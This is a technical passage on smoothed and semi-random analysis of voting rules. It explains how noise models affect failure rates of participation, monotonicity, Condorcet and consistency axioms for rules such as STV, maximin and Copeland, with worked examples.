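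Copying the profile increases the number of voters without changing the histogram. The definition of violation covers only small amounts of noise because at φ = 1 the noisy profile no longer depends on the starting profile.

Satisfying and violating an axiom are not the only possible outcomes. A rule satisfies the axiom if the probability of failure tends to 0 from every starting profile, and violates it if the probability tends to 1 from some starting profile. If the probability tends to one half from every starting profile, the rule does neither. This happens with an artificial axiom that requires the number of voters who rank a first to be even. If the noise can produce every ranking, that number is odd about half of the time in a large electorate, whatever the starting profile. Flanigan and colleagues found no such intermediate case among the rules and axioms they studied.

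At a fixed noise level, their model is a special case of Xia's. The set Π then has m! distributions, one for each ranking a voter could start from, and all of them have the same shape. Xia also allows distributions with different shapes. In the example, π¹ and π² could not come from one noise family at one level, because π¹ gives two rankings a probability of 1/4 and π² gives one ranking a probability of 3/8. The restriction loses little generality, and it has the advantage that φ measures the amount of noise.

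### Impartial Culture and Mallows noise

Impartial Culture is a special case of both models. Xia's model reduces to it when Π contains only the uniform distribution, which leaves the adversary no choice, and the model of Flanigan and colleagues does so when the noise level φ is 1.

Even at lower levels, their adversary can always make the average uniform by spreading the starting ballots equally over all m! rankings, because the noise then moves as much weight onto each ranking as off it. The convex hull of Π therefore contains the uniform distribution, a condition under which several of Xia's theorems apply.

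The best-known noise family is the Mallows model. A ballot turns into another ranking with probability proportional to φᵈ, where d is the number of pairs of candidates that the two rankings order differently. With three candidates and φ = ½, a ballot abc has these chances:

| Ranking after noise | Pairs reversed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 0 | 8/21 |
| acb, bac | 1 | 4/21 each |
| bca, cab | 2 | 2/21 each |
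| cba | 3 | 1/21 |

Baumeister and colleagues also proposed this noise for elections, applying it to each ballot in turn. It fits Xia's conditions if the adversary can choose any central ranking and any φ from some positive minimum up to 1. The minimum is needed because φ = 0 would bring back the worst case.

The Plackett–Luce model gives each candidate a positive strength and builds a ranking from the top, drawing each next candidate with probability proportional to strength. It also fits the smoothed model, provided the strengths have a positive minimum. The same distribution of rankings arises if a voter adds random errors of a particular kind to their true utilities and sorts the candidates by the result. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) uses this form to study how much welfare voting rules lose when an adversary chooses the utilities.

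### Rules and axioms as regions

The theorems cover many rules at once because nearly all are hyperplane rules, which decide by comparing totals that add up over ballots. With three candidates, for instance, and with abc standing for the number of voters who hold that ranking, the Borda score of a minus that of b is

abc + 2·acb − bac − 2·bca + cab − cba.

The points where this sum is 0 form one of Borda's hyperplanes, and the signs of three such sums, one for each pair of candidates, determine the winner. STV with three candidates needs six hyperplanes, three for comparing first-place counts and three for the possible head-to-head contests between the last two candidates. Maximin, Schulze and ranked pairs depend only on how the pairwise margins compare in size, and Kemeny compares the total disagreements of finitely many rankings. With ℓ hyperplanes there are at most 3^ℓ sign patterns, and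 so at most 3^ℓ regions. A rule that compared the product of two candidates' vote shares with the share of a third would have a curved boundary, but no common rule does this.

A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. Xia shows that the histograms at which a rule passes an axiom typically form a union of finitely many polyhedra. (Here a histogram lists numbers of voters rather than shares.) For plurality and the Condorcet criterion, one of them contains the profiles where a is the Condorcet winner and has the most first places, possibly in a tie:

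- (bac + bca + cba) − (abc + acb + cab) ≤ −1, so a beats b.
- (bca + cba + cab) − (abc + acb + bac) ≤ −1, so a beats c.
- (bac + bca) − (abc + acb) ≤ 0, so b has no more first places than a.
- (cab + cba) − (abc + acb) ≤ 0, so c has no more first places than a.

The −1 means "less than 0" because the quantities are whole numbers. There are two more polyhedra of this kind, for b and c. The rest of the passing set consists of profiles without a Condorcet winner, with one polyhedron for each of the 18 patterns of head-to-head wins and ties in which no candidate beats both others.

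Participation compares two profiles, but it fits the same form because removing a ballot lowers one count by 1. For Copeland, Xia defines a polyhedron for each triple of a pattern G₁ of head-to-head results, a ballot R and a second pattern G₂. A profile lies in the polyhedron if at least one voter holds R, the full profile has pattern G₁, and the profile has pattern G₂ after one R ballot is removed. There are finitely many such triples. The rule fails participation at a profile in the polyhedron if a voter with ballot R prefers the Copeland winner under G₂ to the winner under G₁. Describing the failures is enough, because the whole-number points outside a finite union of polyhedra are the whole-number points of another such union.

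Smoothed satisfaction is then the lowest probability with which a random histogram lands in a given union of polyhedra. The basic estimate is for a set of histograms defined by k independent equations and possibly some inequalities. Each count fluctuates on a scale of √n, so the probability that it takes one exact value is of order 1/√n, and the probability that all k equations hold is of order n^(−k/2). *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (Xia, 2020) gives the example of a three-way Borda tie under Impartial Culture. Three equations describe the tie (a ties with b, b with c, and a with c), but any two of them imply the third. So k = 2, and the probability is of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for a two-way tie. Each probability is 0 for any n at which that kind of tie cannot occur.

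If every average the adversary can form is at least some fixed distance from the set, the histogram must deviate from its expected value by at least a fixed share of the electorate to reach the set. The probability of this is exponentially small in the number of voters.

### Seven possible rates

From these estimates Xia derives a lemma that, for any axiom and rule describable by finitely many polyhedra, smoothed satisfaction takes one of seven forms. In the table, each voter tosses a coin to choose between two candidates, and the test is whether the candidates tie exactly, whether they do not tie, or whether the first is ahead.

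| Smoothed satisfaction | Xia's label | Coin example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a tie, n odd |
| exp(−Θ(n)) | very unlikely | a tie, n even, 60–40 coin |
| 1/poly(n) | unlikely | a tie, n even, fair coin |
| between two constants, away from 0 and 1 | medium | first candidate ahead, fair coin |
| 1 − 1/poly(n) | likely | no tie, n even, fair coin |
| 1 − exp(−Θ(n)) | very likely | no tie, n even, 60–40 coin |
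| 1 | 1 | no tie, n odd |

Here 1/poly(n) stands for a quantity that shrinks like a fixed power of n, such as 1/√n or 1/n.

Which case applies depends on where the adversary can put the average. If every possible average is well inside the passing region, satisfaction is very likely. If the average can touch the failing set, but only where that set is thin, like a hyperplane, satisfaction is still likely. If the average can reach a boundary between a passing and a failing region that both have full dimension, as in the example with π¹ and π², satisfaction is at best medium. If the adversary can put the average at a robust counterexample, meaning a failing profile whose close neighbours all fail too, the rule almost never passes in a large election. The two extreme values occur when no failing profile, or no passing one, exists for that number of voters.

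The third row of the table can occur with real voting rules. Suppose that on average a and b tie head to head and both beat everyone else, but plurality elects c. With an even number of voters, plurality satisfies the Condorcet criterion only if a and b tie exactly, since otherwise one of them is the Condorcet winner. Such a tie has probability of order 1/√n. With an odd number of voters, no tie is possible, and the probability that plurality satisfies the criterion is exponentially small.

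### Objections and replies

Reviewers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, raised several objections to *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) in their published reports, including one to the name "smoothed". Smoothed analysis takes the worst input and adds noise, while Xia's adversary picks the worst distributions from a family, which statisticians had done before. In later papers, Xia mostly calls the model "semi-random".

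If the average preferences are cyclic, the ballots will still be cyclic after the noise, and Flanigan and colleagues prove that failures of several axioms persist in the same way. Another reviewer therefore saw no point in applying the method to Condorcet cycles. But the method is still useful there, because a failure that survives the noise does not depend on one contrived profile, and worst-case analysis cannot establish that.

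The assumption of independent noise is a more serious problem. A reviewer noted that it may be unrealistic when voters are connected in a network. Xia replies that the underlying preferences can be correlated in any way and that independent noise is standard in psychology and economics. But voters can also change their minds together, for example after a scandal in the last week of a campaign. Flanigan and colleagues call independence a strong assumption and say it is hard to relax while still allowing noise of almost any shape. The framework also doesn't include every older model. In Impartial Anonymous Culture, every histogram is equally likely, so the ballots are dependent, and Xia describes the two approaches as not directly comparable.

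Xia (2023), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, relaxes the assumption by adding a second adversary. The first adversary assigns distributions as before, and the voters draw their ballots. The second adversary then looks at the ballots and changes up to a share ψ of them, which can introduce strong correlations. Setting ψ = 0 gives the original model.

Even a small ψ greatly raises the probability of events that are rare only because they need a near-tie. If a million voters toss fair coins, the lead is usually about a thousand votes, so an exact tie is rare. An adversary who can change 1% of the ballots can shift the lead by up to 20,000 votes and so can almost always force a tie. Xia finds the same effect on the probability that a coalition of voters can change the result. Once ψ is positive, this probability is 0, exponentially small or of constant order, and no longer decays slowly, like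 1/√n. Favourable results based on near-ties being rare therefore require shocks to different voters to cancel out. Robust counterexamples don't require this, because the failure already exists before the second adversary acts.

Xia names strict positivity as the model's main remaining limitation, since it requires every ranking to be possible for every voter, including the complete reverse of what they think. Xia notes that many widely used distributions meet this condition and that the second adversary partly makes up for it. Flanigan and colleagues object mainly that the condition hides the effect of very small probabilities. Their general bounds on failure are proportional to 1/(√n · p^(3/2)), where p is the smallest probability of any ranking, so halving p means that the same guarantee needs eight times as many voters. With ten candidates and Mallows noise at φ = ½, a complete reversal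 has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶. Ignoring other constants, the bound is uninformative below about 10⁴⁸ voters.

The true probability of failure may be far below such a bound, but not always. Suppose 100 voters rank ten candidates, all with a and b in the top two places. Under the same noise, each voter puts a or b last with probability at most 1/256, so with probability at least 61% nobody does, and a and b tie under veto. Swapping neighbouring candidates can change the scores under plurality and Borda, and Flanigan and colleagues prove much better bounds on the frequency of ties for these rules.

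All of these rates hold the number of candidates fixed while the number of voters grows, and Xia concedes that the hidden constants may grow exponentially with the number of candidates. The theorems are therefore a poor guide to elections with few voters and many candidates. On PrefLib data, Xia found ties in 1.6% of elections under Borda but 31.3% under veto, and attributes the veto figure to elections with more candidates than voters. Each voter ranks only one candidate last, so if there are at least two more candidates than voters, at least two candidates are never ranked last and tie for first under veto.

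## Where smoothing helps: single voters and small groups

One voter can cause a participation or monotonicity failure only if a single ballot can change the winner, which in a large electorate requires a near-tie somewhere in the count. The adversary can choose preferences that produce a near-tie on average, but the noise shifts the totals by roughly √n votes, so they seldom end up within one vote of each other.

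### An STV election on the boundary

Suppose 40 of 132 voters start with abc, 41 with bca and 51 with cab, and Mallows noise with φ = 0.1 then acts on each ballot. A voter's first choice keeps the top place with probability 100/111, and the second and third choices take it with probabilities 10/111 and 1/111. On average, a and b therefore have exactly 41 first places each, and c has 50. STV removes a or b first. If it removes a, then b beats c, and if it removes b, then c beats a.

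With 100 copies of this electorate, there are 13,200 voters, and a's lead over b in first places averages zero with a standard deviation of about 48. Assume that the tie-breaker removes a when the two are level, so c wins if the lead is at least 1. If the lead is exactly 1 and one abc voter stays home, a drops out and b wins, which that voter prefers. With a larger lead, one absence changes nothing. With no lead, b wins, and only voters who rank b first could change that by leaving, but they already have their favorite. So participation fails when the lead is exactly 1, which has a probability of about 0.8%.

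Mono¹ fails at the same profiles. If the lead is 1 and a single voter who ranked a first moves c to the top, a loses one first-place vote and drops out, and c then loses to b.

If several abc voters may stay home together, participation fails whenever the lead is between 1 and the size of the group.

| Group size | Failure with 13,200 voters | Failure with 1,320,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
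| 10 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 35% | 4% |
| 500 | 50% | 35% |

The square roots of the two electorates' sizes are about 115 and 1,149. A group much smaller than the square root of its electorate's size rarely matters, but a group of about that size often does.

### Failures that take up no volume

Flanigan and colleagues prove two lemmas that generalize this picture. Both use the fact that the histogram after noise is an average of n independent random ballots, so in a large electorate it approximately follows a multivariate normal distribution. Let p be the smallest probability with which the noise turns a ballot into any given ranking. For every convex set of histograms, the probability that the noisy histogram falls in the set differs from the normal approximation by O((m!)^(7/4) / (√n · p^(3/2))).

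If p is positive, the normal distribution spreads out in every direction, so it gives probability 0 to any set without volume (measure zero), such as a line in a plane. This leads to the first lemma. If finitely many convex sets without volume contain all the histograms at which a rule fails an axiom, the probability of failure is at most the number of sets times the approximation error, so it tends to 0 at a rate of 1/√n from every starting profile.

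The lemma implies that ties become rare at this rate under a rule that returns a single winner everywhere except on its hyperplanes. Copeland is the exception among the rules that Flanigan and colleagues study. Its three-way ties fill a region, so it smoothed-violates the requirement of a single winner.

Participation does not quite fit the lemma, because the failing profiles can lie next to a boundary instead of on it. In the STV election the critical lead is one vote, a difference of 1/n in the shares. The failing profiles for each n therefore lie on a different surface parallel to the boundary, and no finite collection of surfaces contains them all.

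### Thick hyperplanes

The other lemma replaces the surface with a slab. Take any hyperplane and all histograms within distance δ of it, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences in the shares. After noise, the probability that the histogram lies in this slab is

O( δ√n / √p + 1 / (√n · p^(3/2)) ).

The first term comes from the normal distribution. Its standard deviation is at least of order √(p/n) in every direction, so a slab of width δ has probability at most of order δ√(n/p). The other term is the approximation error again. The sum tends to 0 if δ shrinks faster than 1/√n.

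To use this for groups, Flanigan and colleagues define ρ(n)-group-stability. A rule has this property at a profile if its winners stay the same however at most ρ(n) voters change their ballots. Suppose k voters can change the winners:

1. Their ballots account for k/n of the total, so the histogram moves by a distance of at most 2k/n. The same limit holds if they stay home.
2. The winners are constant inside each region, so the straight line from the old histogram to the new one must meet one of the rule's hyperplanes.
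3. The original histogram is therefore within 2k/n of a hyperplane. If k is o(√n), this distance shrinks faster than 1/√n, and the lemma applies.
4. The rule has finitely many hyperplanes, so adding up their slabs still gives a probability that tends to 0.

Hence every hyperplane rule smoothed-satisfies group stability for groups of size o(√n). If no group of this size can change the outcome, none can gain by abstaining or make a winner lose by ranking it higher. These rules therefore also smoothed-satisfy participation and monotonicity for such groups, including Mono¹, which is monotonicity for a single voter. STV, Baldwin, Nanson and Coombs violate monotonicity in the worst case but smoothed-satisfy Mono¹.

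Convergence can be very slow for the larger groups that the theorem allows. With a bloc of n^0.4 voters, the first term of the bound shrinks like n^(−0.1). That factor is about 0.25 with a million voters and still 0.1 with ten billion.

### The exact rate for participation

Xia, in *The Semi-Random Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, the published version of the 2021 paper on axioms, gives a rate that is tight in both directions. The theorem covers these rules, with suitable tie-breaking:

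- maximin, Schulze, ranked pairs and Copeland
- STV and other rules, such as Baldwin and Coombs, that remove the candidate with the lowest score in each round
- Condorcetified scoring rules, which elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the winner under a scoring rule, as Black does with Borda

Suppose the adversary's set of distributions Π is strictly positive and closed, and its convex hull contains the uniform distribution. Then, for large enough n, the smoothed satisfaction of participation under each of these rules is 1 − Θ(1/√n).

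The paper's introduction gives this result for three or more candidates, but the theorem requires at least four. The result is false for three candidates, because maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order never fails participation in that case.

The upper bound on the rate holds for the same reason as before. For the lower bound, Xia constructs, for each rule, a type of profile where participation fails and that the noise produces often enough. For maximin with four candidates, the margins are as follows.

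| Contest | Margin |
|---|---|
| a over b | 1 |
| d over a | 5 |
| c over b | 5 |
| a over c | 9 |
| b over d | 13 |
| c over d | 17 |

Candidates a and b tie for the best worst margin, −5. The profile contains at least one cbad ballot and one dabc ballot. If the tie-breaker picks a, a cbad voter does better by staying home, because d's margin over a then rises to 6, c's margin over b falls to 4, and b wins. If it picks b, a dabc voter does better by staying home, because a then wins.

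This construction needs one exact equality, between the margin of d over a and that of c over b, and its other conditions are all inequalities. When the average of the voters' distributions is uniform, all six margins fluctuate around zero on a scale of √n, so they satisfy inequalities like these with constant probability. The equality contributes the factor 1/√n.

When the convex hull does not contain the uniform distribution, Xia's general lemma gives three cases. If no failing profile exists for that number of voters, the satisfaction is exactly 1. If failing profiles exist but the adversary cannot bring the average of the voters' distributions to the boundaries where they lie, the probability of failure is exponentially small, as with STV when every voter's ranking is a slightly noisy version of abc. Otherwise the probability of failure is Θ(n^(−k/2)), where k is the smallest number of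 independent equations that describe a failing boundary the adversary can reach.

Xia summarises this as faster convergence, but it need not be strictly faster, because k can still be 1. In the STV election, for example, suppose Π contains only the noisy versions of abc, bca and cab. None of them gives the ranking acb a probability above about 8%, so no mixture of them is uniform, but the adversary can force a failure probability of about 0.96/√n.

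### The price of Condorcet's criterion

A failure rate of 1/√n may not be low enough if each failure does enough harm. Xia (2021), in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion*, gives the example of a failure that leads to a new vote, at a cost proportional to n. The expected cost then grows in proportion to √n. If instead every voter complains publicly and everyone else suffers a little from reading each complaint, the total harm from a failure is of order n², and the expected harm is about √n per person.

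Moulin's theorem shows that no rule can satisfy both the Condorcet criterion and participation at every profile, but it does not rule out a rule that fails extremely rarely. Xia proves that no such rule exists. Suppose there are at least four candidates and at least 12 voters, Π meets the same three conditions as before, and B is any group size from 1 to √n. Then, for every rule, the smoothed probability of satisfying both the Condorcet criterion and participation for groups of up to B voters is at most 1 − Ω(B/√n).

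The proof scales up the ten-ballot argument for Moulin's theorem. That argument is a tree with the ten ballots at its root and branches that add or remove blocs of voters, and every rule breaks one of the two axioms somewhere on the tree. Xia starts instead from a profile of n voters in which every ranking has nearly the same share. The margins are of order √n, in roughly the same proportions as in the ten ballots. For each ballot that the original argument adds or removes, Xia has √n voters reverse their ballots in groups of B, so the number of voters stays the same.

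If a group of voters with the same ranking can gain by reversing their ballots, participation fails at the profile before the reversal, the profile after it, or both. Suppose B voters with ranking R reverse their ballots, and the winner changes from x to y, which R ranks higher. Let z be the winner if these voters stay home. If R ranks z above x, they would have gained by staying home before the reversal. Otherwise, R ranks z below y, so voters who sincerely hold the reversed ranking prefer z to y and would gain by staying home after the reversal.

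The old tree adds or removes 20 ballots in total, so the enlarged tree has 20√n/B steps, and at least one of its profiles violates an axiom. Many trees start from each root, and each profile belongs to many trees. Xia bounds both numbers and concludes that the number of violating profiles is at least of order B/√n times the number of roots. The roots are not rare, because margins of order √n are typical when the average is uniform. The adversary can therefore make a violation occur with probability of order B/√n.

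For single voters, the bound matches the rate for Copeland, maximin, ranked pairs and Schulze. These rules always satisfy the Condorcet criterion and violate participation with probability of order 1/√n, so no rule can improve on them by more than a constant factor, which may depend exponentially on the number of candidates. Scoring rules and STV do worse on the two axioms together, since the adversary can make them violate the Condorcet criterion with a probability that does not shrink as n grows.

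Xia conjectured that the bound is also tight for larger groups. In the model of Flanigan and colleagues, the lemma on thick hyperplanes implies this for participation. At a fixed noise level, any hyperplane rule, including every Condorcet rule defined above, fails participation for groups of B = o(√n) voters with probability O(B/√n).

Xia proves the same lower bound for the Condorcet criterion combined with each of three other properties. The first is immunity to a complete reversal of one's ballot. The second is strategy-proofness, which requires that no group of up to B voters gain by misreporting their rankings. The third is Maskin monotonicity, which requires that a winner keep winning as long as no voter moves a candidate from below the winner to above it.

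Maskin monotonicity is much stronger than Mono¹, and it conflicts with the Condorcet criterion with only three candidates. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a modest margin, and the rule elects a. If enough bca voters switch to cba, c beats both rivals, so the Condorcet criterion requires c to win. Maskin monotonicity requires a to keep winning, because a is last on those ballots before and after the switch. Classical monotonicity allows the winner to change because it does not apply when voters reorder the other candidates, so maximin can satisfy it at every profile.

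### Rarely decisive, still perverse

Participation fails about as rarely as a single ballot changes the winner. Xia's 2023 paper on coalitions measures how often a coalition of up to B voters can change the winner. For many rules, including Borda, STV, maximin, Copeland, ranked pairs and Schulze, and for many choices of Π, including Impartial Culture, the probability is Θ(min{B/√n, 1}). Each additional member adds about the same probability, of order 1/√n, while the coalition is smaller than √n. The same rate holds for coalitions whose members all gain by misreporting their preferences. The upper bound holds for every rule defined by hyperplanes. The best lower bound previously known for a single manipulator under Borda or STV was of order 1/n^67.

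A coalition is much less likely to be able to make the lowest-scoring candidate win. Under a scoring rule other than veto, the probability that B voters can do this is Θ(min{B/√n, 1}^(m−1)), because all m candidates must be nearly tied, which takes m − 1 near-equalities at once. With four candidates, the probability is of order n^(−3/2) for a single voter, and doubling a small coalition multiplies it by about eight.

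In Xia's theorems, participation failures have probability of order 1/√n, the same order as a single voter's chance of changing the result. Smoothing makes harmful votes rare because it makes all decisive votes rare, but a decisive vote can still harm the voter who casts it. In the STV election, an abc voter's ballot changes the result only if it lifts a past b, and then c always wins instead of b. The voter prefers b to c, so voting has a tiny chance of harming them and no chance of helping them.

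The generality of the group theorem has the same drawback. It applies to all hyperplane rules, including the one that elects the candidate with the most last-place votes. Support hurts a candidate under that rule, yet the rule smoothed-satisfies Mono¹ and participation, since one ballot rarely changes its outcome either. Smoothed satisfaction for small groups is therefore weak evidence that a rule treats votes sensibly, though it does mean that a voter need not worry much about being the exceptional case. Xia concedes that the general message is not surprising and sees the theorems as valuable for their exact rates.

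### How many voters it takes

The general bounds of Flanigan and colleagues require a number of voters that grows with the cube of 1/p, and they also contain a factor of (m!)^(7/4). Even with five candidates and completely uniform noise, where p is 1/120, the bound is uninformative below about 3 × 10¹³ voters, ignoring its remaining constant. Actual failures can become rare with far fewer voters, as in the STV election with 13,200.

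Some dependence on p is unavoidable. Flanigan and colleagues consider noise that turns a ballot into each other ranking with probability ε. With three candidates and ε equal to one in a million, all of 10,000 ballots stay the same about 95% of the time, so if the starting profile violates an axiom, the noisy one almost always does too. In general, n must be much larger than 1/(ε · m!) before the noise changes anything, so the required number of voters grows at least in proportion to 1/p.

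This type of noise is deliberately unfavourable. Under Mallows noise, the least likely ballot also has a tiny probability, but small changes to a ballot are common, and for some rules they are enough for smoothing to help. Flanigan and colleagues calculate how many voters each of four rules needs before ties and successful strategic voting by one person become rare.

| Rule | For ties to be rare | For strategic voting to be rare |
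|---|---|---|
| Plurality | far more than m⁵/φ is enough | far more than m⁵/φ is enough |
| Borda | far more than m⁶/φ is enough | far more than m⁸/φ is enough |
| Veto | at least of order 1/φ^(m−2) | at least of order 1/φ^(m−2) |
| Maximin | at least of order 1/(m · φ^⌊m/2⌋) | at least of order 1/(m · φ^⌊m/4⌋) |

The proof for plurality shows why small changes suffice. The winner almost surely comes from the candidates whose expected number of first places is at least n/(2m). For any two of these, the difference in first places has a variance of at least about φn/(2m), because a swap at the top of a ballot is fairly likely. The two therefore tie exactly with probability O(√(m/(nφ))), and summing this over all pairs gives the bound.

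Veto counts only last places, so if every voter initially ranks candidates a and b in the top two places, a tie between them tends to survive the noise. The tie also allows strategic voting. A voter who prefers a to b can make a the only winner by ranking b last, provided another voter also ranks last the candidate this voter had there. Maximin has a similar weakness, because noise rarely reverses the order of candidates who start half a ballot apart, so the margin between them hardly changes.

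Flanigan and colleagues illustrate the gap with six candidates. When φ falls from 1/5 to 1/10, doubling the number of voters is enough to keep ties about as rare as before under plurality or Borda. Veto needs at least 16 times as many voters, and maximin at least 8 times as many.

The comparison is less clear at higher noise because the table gives sufficient numbers of voters for plurality but necessary numbers for veto and maximin. With ten candidates and φ = ½, again ignoring constants, about 200,000 voters are enough for plurality, while veto needs at least 256 and maximin at least about 3. These bounds do not show which rule needs more voters. With φ = 0.01, plurality needs the fewest, since about 10⁷ voters are enough for it, while veto needs at least 10¹⁶ and maximin at least 10⁹.

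Guarantees against larger groups require many more voters. For groups of n^q voters, with q below ½, the bound for plurality requires n to be far larger than (m⁵/φ)^(1/(1−2q)). With five candidates and φ = ½, that threshold is 6,250 for a single voter (q = 0) and about 10¹⁹ for groups of n^0.4 voters.

None of the four results shows how quickly participation or monotonicity failures disappear. Plurality, Borda and veto satisfy both axioms at every profile. Maximin is always monotone, and the lower bounds for it concern ties and misreported rankings, not abstention.

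The three-candidate election gives some indication of how noise affects STV. If φ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the adversary adjusts the starting ballots to keep a and b level on average, the probability that a single voter can benefit by abstaining rises from about 0.96/√n to 2.9/√n. Keeping that probability the same with ten times less noise therefore requires roughly ten times as many voters. The growth is moderate here because the critical comparison is between first-place counts, as it is under plurality.

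## Where smoothing does not help: consistency and large groups

One voter, or a group much smaller than √n, can cause a failure only when some count is nearly tied, and noise makes near-ties unlikely. Other failures do not depend on a near-tie. If a rule fails an axiom at a profile and would still fail after a few percent of the ballots changed, noise that changes fewer ballots than that does not remove the failure. As the number of voters grows, the noise becomes more certain to stay below that limit.

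### A ball of counterexamples

Flanigan and colleagues state this as a lemma. Suppose that, for some profile P and some r > 0, a rule fails an axiom at every profile whose histogram lies within distance r of P's and whose number of voters is a multiple of P's. Distance is again the sum of the absolute differences in the shares. Then there is a noise level φ > 0 such that, for any number of copies of P and any noise up to φ, the rule fails the axiom with probability at least 1 − exp(−r²n/2), where n is the total number of voters. The rule therefore smoothed-violates the axiom.

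An elementary proof takes four steps.

1. Without noise no ballot changes, and the noise varies continuously with φ. So for small φ each ballot changes with probability at most δ, where we can make δ as small as we like.
2. A changed ballot takes 1/n from the share of one ranking and adds 1/n to another, so it moves the histogram by 2/n. To leave the ball, at least rn/2 ballots must change.
3. The ballots change independently, so any given set of rn/2 ballots all change with probability at most δ^(rn/2). There are at most 2ⁿ such sets. The probability of leaving the ball is therefore at most (2δ^(r/2))ⁿ.
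4. Choose δ small enough that 2δ^(r/2) ≤ exp(−r²/2).

Flanigan and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent quantities is far from its mean. Their concentration lemma drops the minus sign in the exponent, and their proof treats a changed ballot as moving the histogram by 1/n instead of 2/n. Neither slip affects the conclusion. With the correct distance, Hoeffding's inequality gives 1 − exp(−r²n/8) if each ballot changes with probability at most r/4. This bound has a weaker exponent but allows far more noise. For r = 0.1, it allows 2.5% of the ballots to change on average, while the four steps above work only if fewer than one in a million do.

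### Why noise does not restore consistency

For smoothing not to help with consistency, a nearby profile must also fail, meaning that it can be split into parts whose outcomes agree with each other but differ from the outcome of the whole. An example with fifteen voters shows why the split of the original profile still works.

| | abc | bca | cab | acb | Head-to-head results | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
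| Part 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | a beats c 3–2 and b 5–0 | a |
| Part 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | a beats b 7–3, b beats c 7–3, c beats a 6–4 | a |
| All | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | c beats a 8–7 and b 8–7 | c |

In part 2, a has the smallest defeat, so maximin, Kemeny, ranked pairs and Schulze all elect a. Black's rule also elects a, which has 11 Borda points against 10 for b and 9 for c.

Now suppose we take z copies, which makes 15z voters, and fewer than z/2 of those voters, or fewer than one in 30, change their ballots. Every voter stays in the part they came from.

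- In the whole electorate, c led each rival by z votes. One changed ballot reduces a lead by at most 2, so c still leads both.
- In part 1, a led c by z votes and still leads for the same reason.
- In part 2, a lost to c by 2z votes, while b and c each had a defeat of 4z. One changed ballot closes the gap between two margins by at most 4, so a's defeat is still the smallest.

Maximin therefore still elects a in both parts and c when the parts are combined. These profiles fill a ball of radius 1/15, so the lemma applies.

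Flanigan and colleagues give the general argument. Suppose an electorate is split into parts that all elect the same winners, the whole elects different ones, and none of these results changes at any profile within distance ε. If the smallest part contains a share p of the voters, every profile within pε of the whole is also a counterexample to consistency. The factor p is needed because all the changed ballots may be in the smallest part, where they weigh 1/p times as much as in the whole. For a hyperplane rule, such an ε exists whenever none of these profiles lies on one of the hyperplanes.

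They conclude that maximin, Kemeny and Copeland smoothed-violate consistency. Scoring rules satisfy it at every profile, so noise cannot matter for them.

Copeland needs a separate example because it has a three-way tie in part 2 above. Ten ballots are enough. Five form a cycle (2 abc, 1 bca and 2 cab), and the other five swap b and c (2 acb, 1 cba and 2 bac). In each half, every candidate beats one rival, so all three tie, and this tie survives small changes. In the union, a beats both rivals by 6 to 4 and wins alone, although consistency requires all three to win. If each part must have a single winner, an example needs at least five candidates. With fewer, a sole Copeland win survives small changes only if the winner beats everyone, and a candidate who beats everyone in both parts also does so in the union.

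The negative result also holds for every Condorcet rule that returns a single winner everywhere except on finitely many hyperplanes, including ranked pairs, Schulze and Black. Start from many copies of the balanced cycle with 2 abc, 2 bca and 2 cab, and adjust the shares slightly so that the profile lies on none of the hyperplanes. The rule elects one candidate, say a, and still does so after small changes. For every six of these voters, add the three from the nine-voter proof, two with acb and one with cab. These three elect a on their own, but in the combined group c beats both rivals by about 5 to 4 and so wins. As before, rotating the names covers the cases where the rule elects b or c. Smoothing therefore does not remove the conflict that Young and Levenglick found between consistency and the Condorcet criterion.

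### The seventeen-voter election under noise

Flanigan and colleagues state no result on consistency for STV, so the following argument is derived from their lemma. It uses the seventeen-voter election, an example by the political scientist Steven Brams that is reproduced in *Instant Runoff Can Hurt Your Preferred Candidate, North Carolinians* (2008). At P, the ballots are 6 ABC, 5 CAB, 4 BCA and 2 BAC, and A wins. At P′, the two BAC voters have switched to ABC, and C wins.

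Taking z copies again gives 17z voters. Each of the three failures depends on a few comparisons, all decided by at least z votes.

| Requirement | Fails at | What the voters do | Closest comparisons, per 17 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mono² | P | the two BAC voters raise A | B ahead of C 6–5 before; C ahead of B 5–4 and C beats A 9–8 after |
| Participation, any group size | P′ | five ABC voters stay home | C ahead of B 5–4 and C beats A 9–8 with them; B ahead of A 4–3 without them |
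| Consistency | P′ | they divide into groups of 11 and 6 | C ahead of B 5–4 and C beats A 9–8 in the whole; A and B ahead of C 4–3 in the larger part |

One changed ballot narrows any of these gaps by at most 2, so if fewer than z/2 ballots change (fewer than one in 34), every comparison comes out as before. Enough voters with unchanged ballots remain to repeat the manoeuvre. For Mono², the unchanged BAC voters raise A. For participation, 5z of the unchanged ABC voters stay home, and more than 7z are available. For consistency, everyone stays in their original part. Each failure therefore occurs throughout a ball of radius 1/17, so STV smoothed-violates all three requirements. By the lemma, the probability of failure is at least 1 − exp(−n/578).

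Consistency also fails under more noise than the proof allows. Under Mallows noise with φ = 0.05, nearly one ballot in ten changes, but many of the changes cancel out or do not affect the critical comparisons. At P′, C still beats A by an average of 1.3% of the voters. With 1,700 voters, consistency fails at least about 95% of the time, and with 17,000 it holds less than one time in a million. C's average lead disappears at φ ≈ 0.067, and at higher noise the adversary would have to start from a different profile.

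Mono² fails in the same way under other elimination rules. In the pair of 25-voter profiles on which every round-by-round scoring elimination with three candidates fails, all the deciding comparisons are strict, so Baldwin and Coombs smoothed-violate Mono². The 14 ballots on which Nanson fails are also the centre of such a ball. For STV with four candidates, Brams and Fishburn give an example with 7 abcd, 6 bacd, 5 cbad and 3 dcba. Candidate a wins, but if the three dcba voters raise a from last place to first, b wins instead. That failure persists if fewer than one ballot in 42 changes.

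Xia defined Mono¹ and Mono² and remarked that their smoothed satisfaction might differ, but left the question aside. These results show that it does differ under STV, even though the two versions are equivalent in the worst case. The adversary can push the probability of satisfying Mono¹ below 1 only by an amount of order 1/√n, but can make the probability of satisfying Mono² exponentially small.

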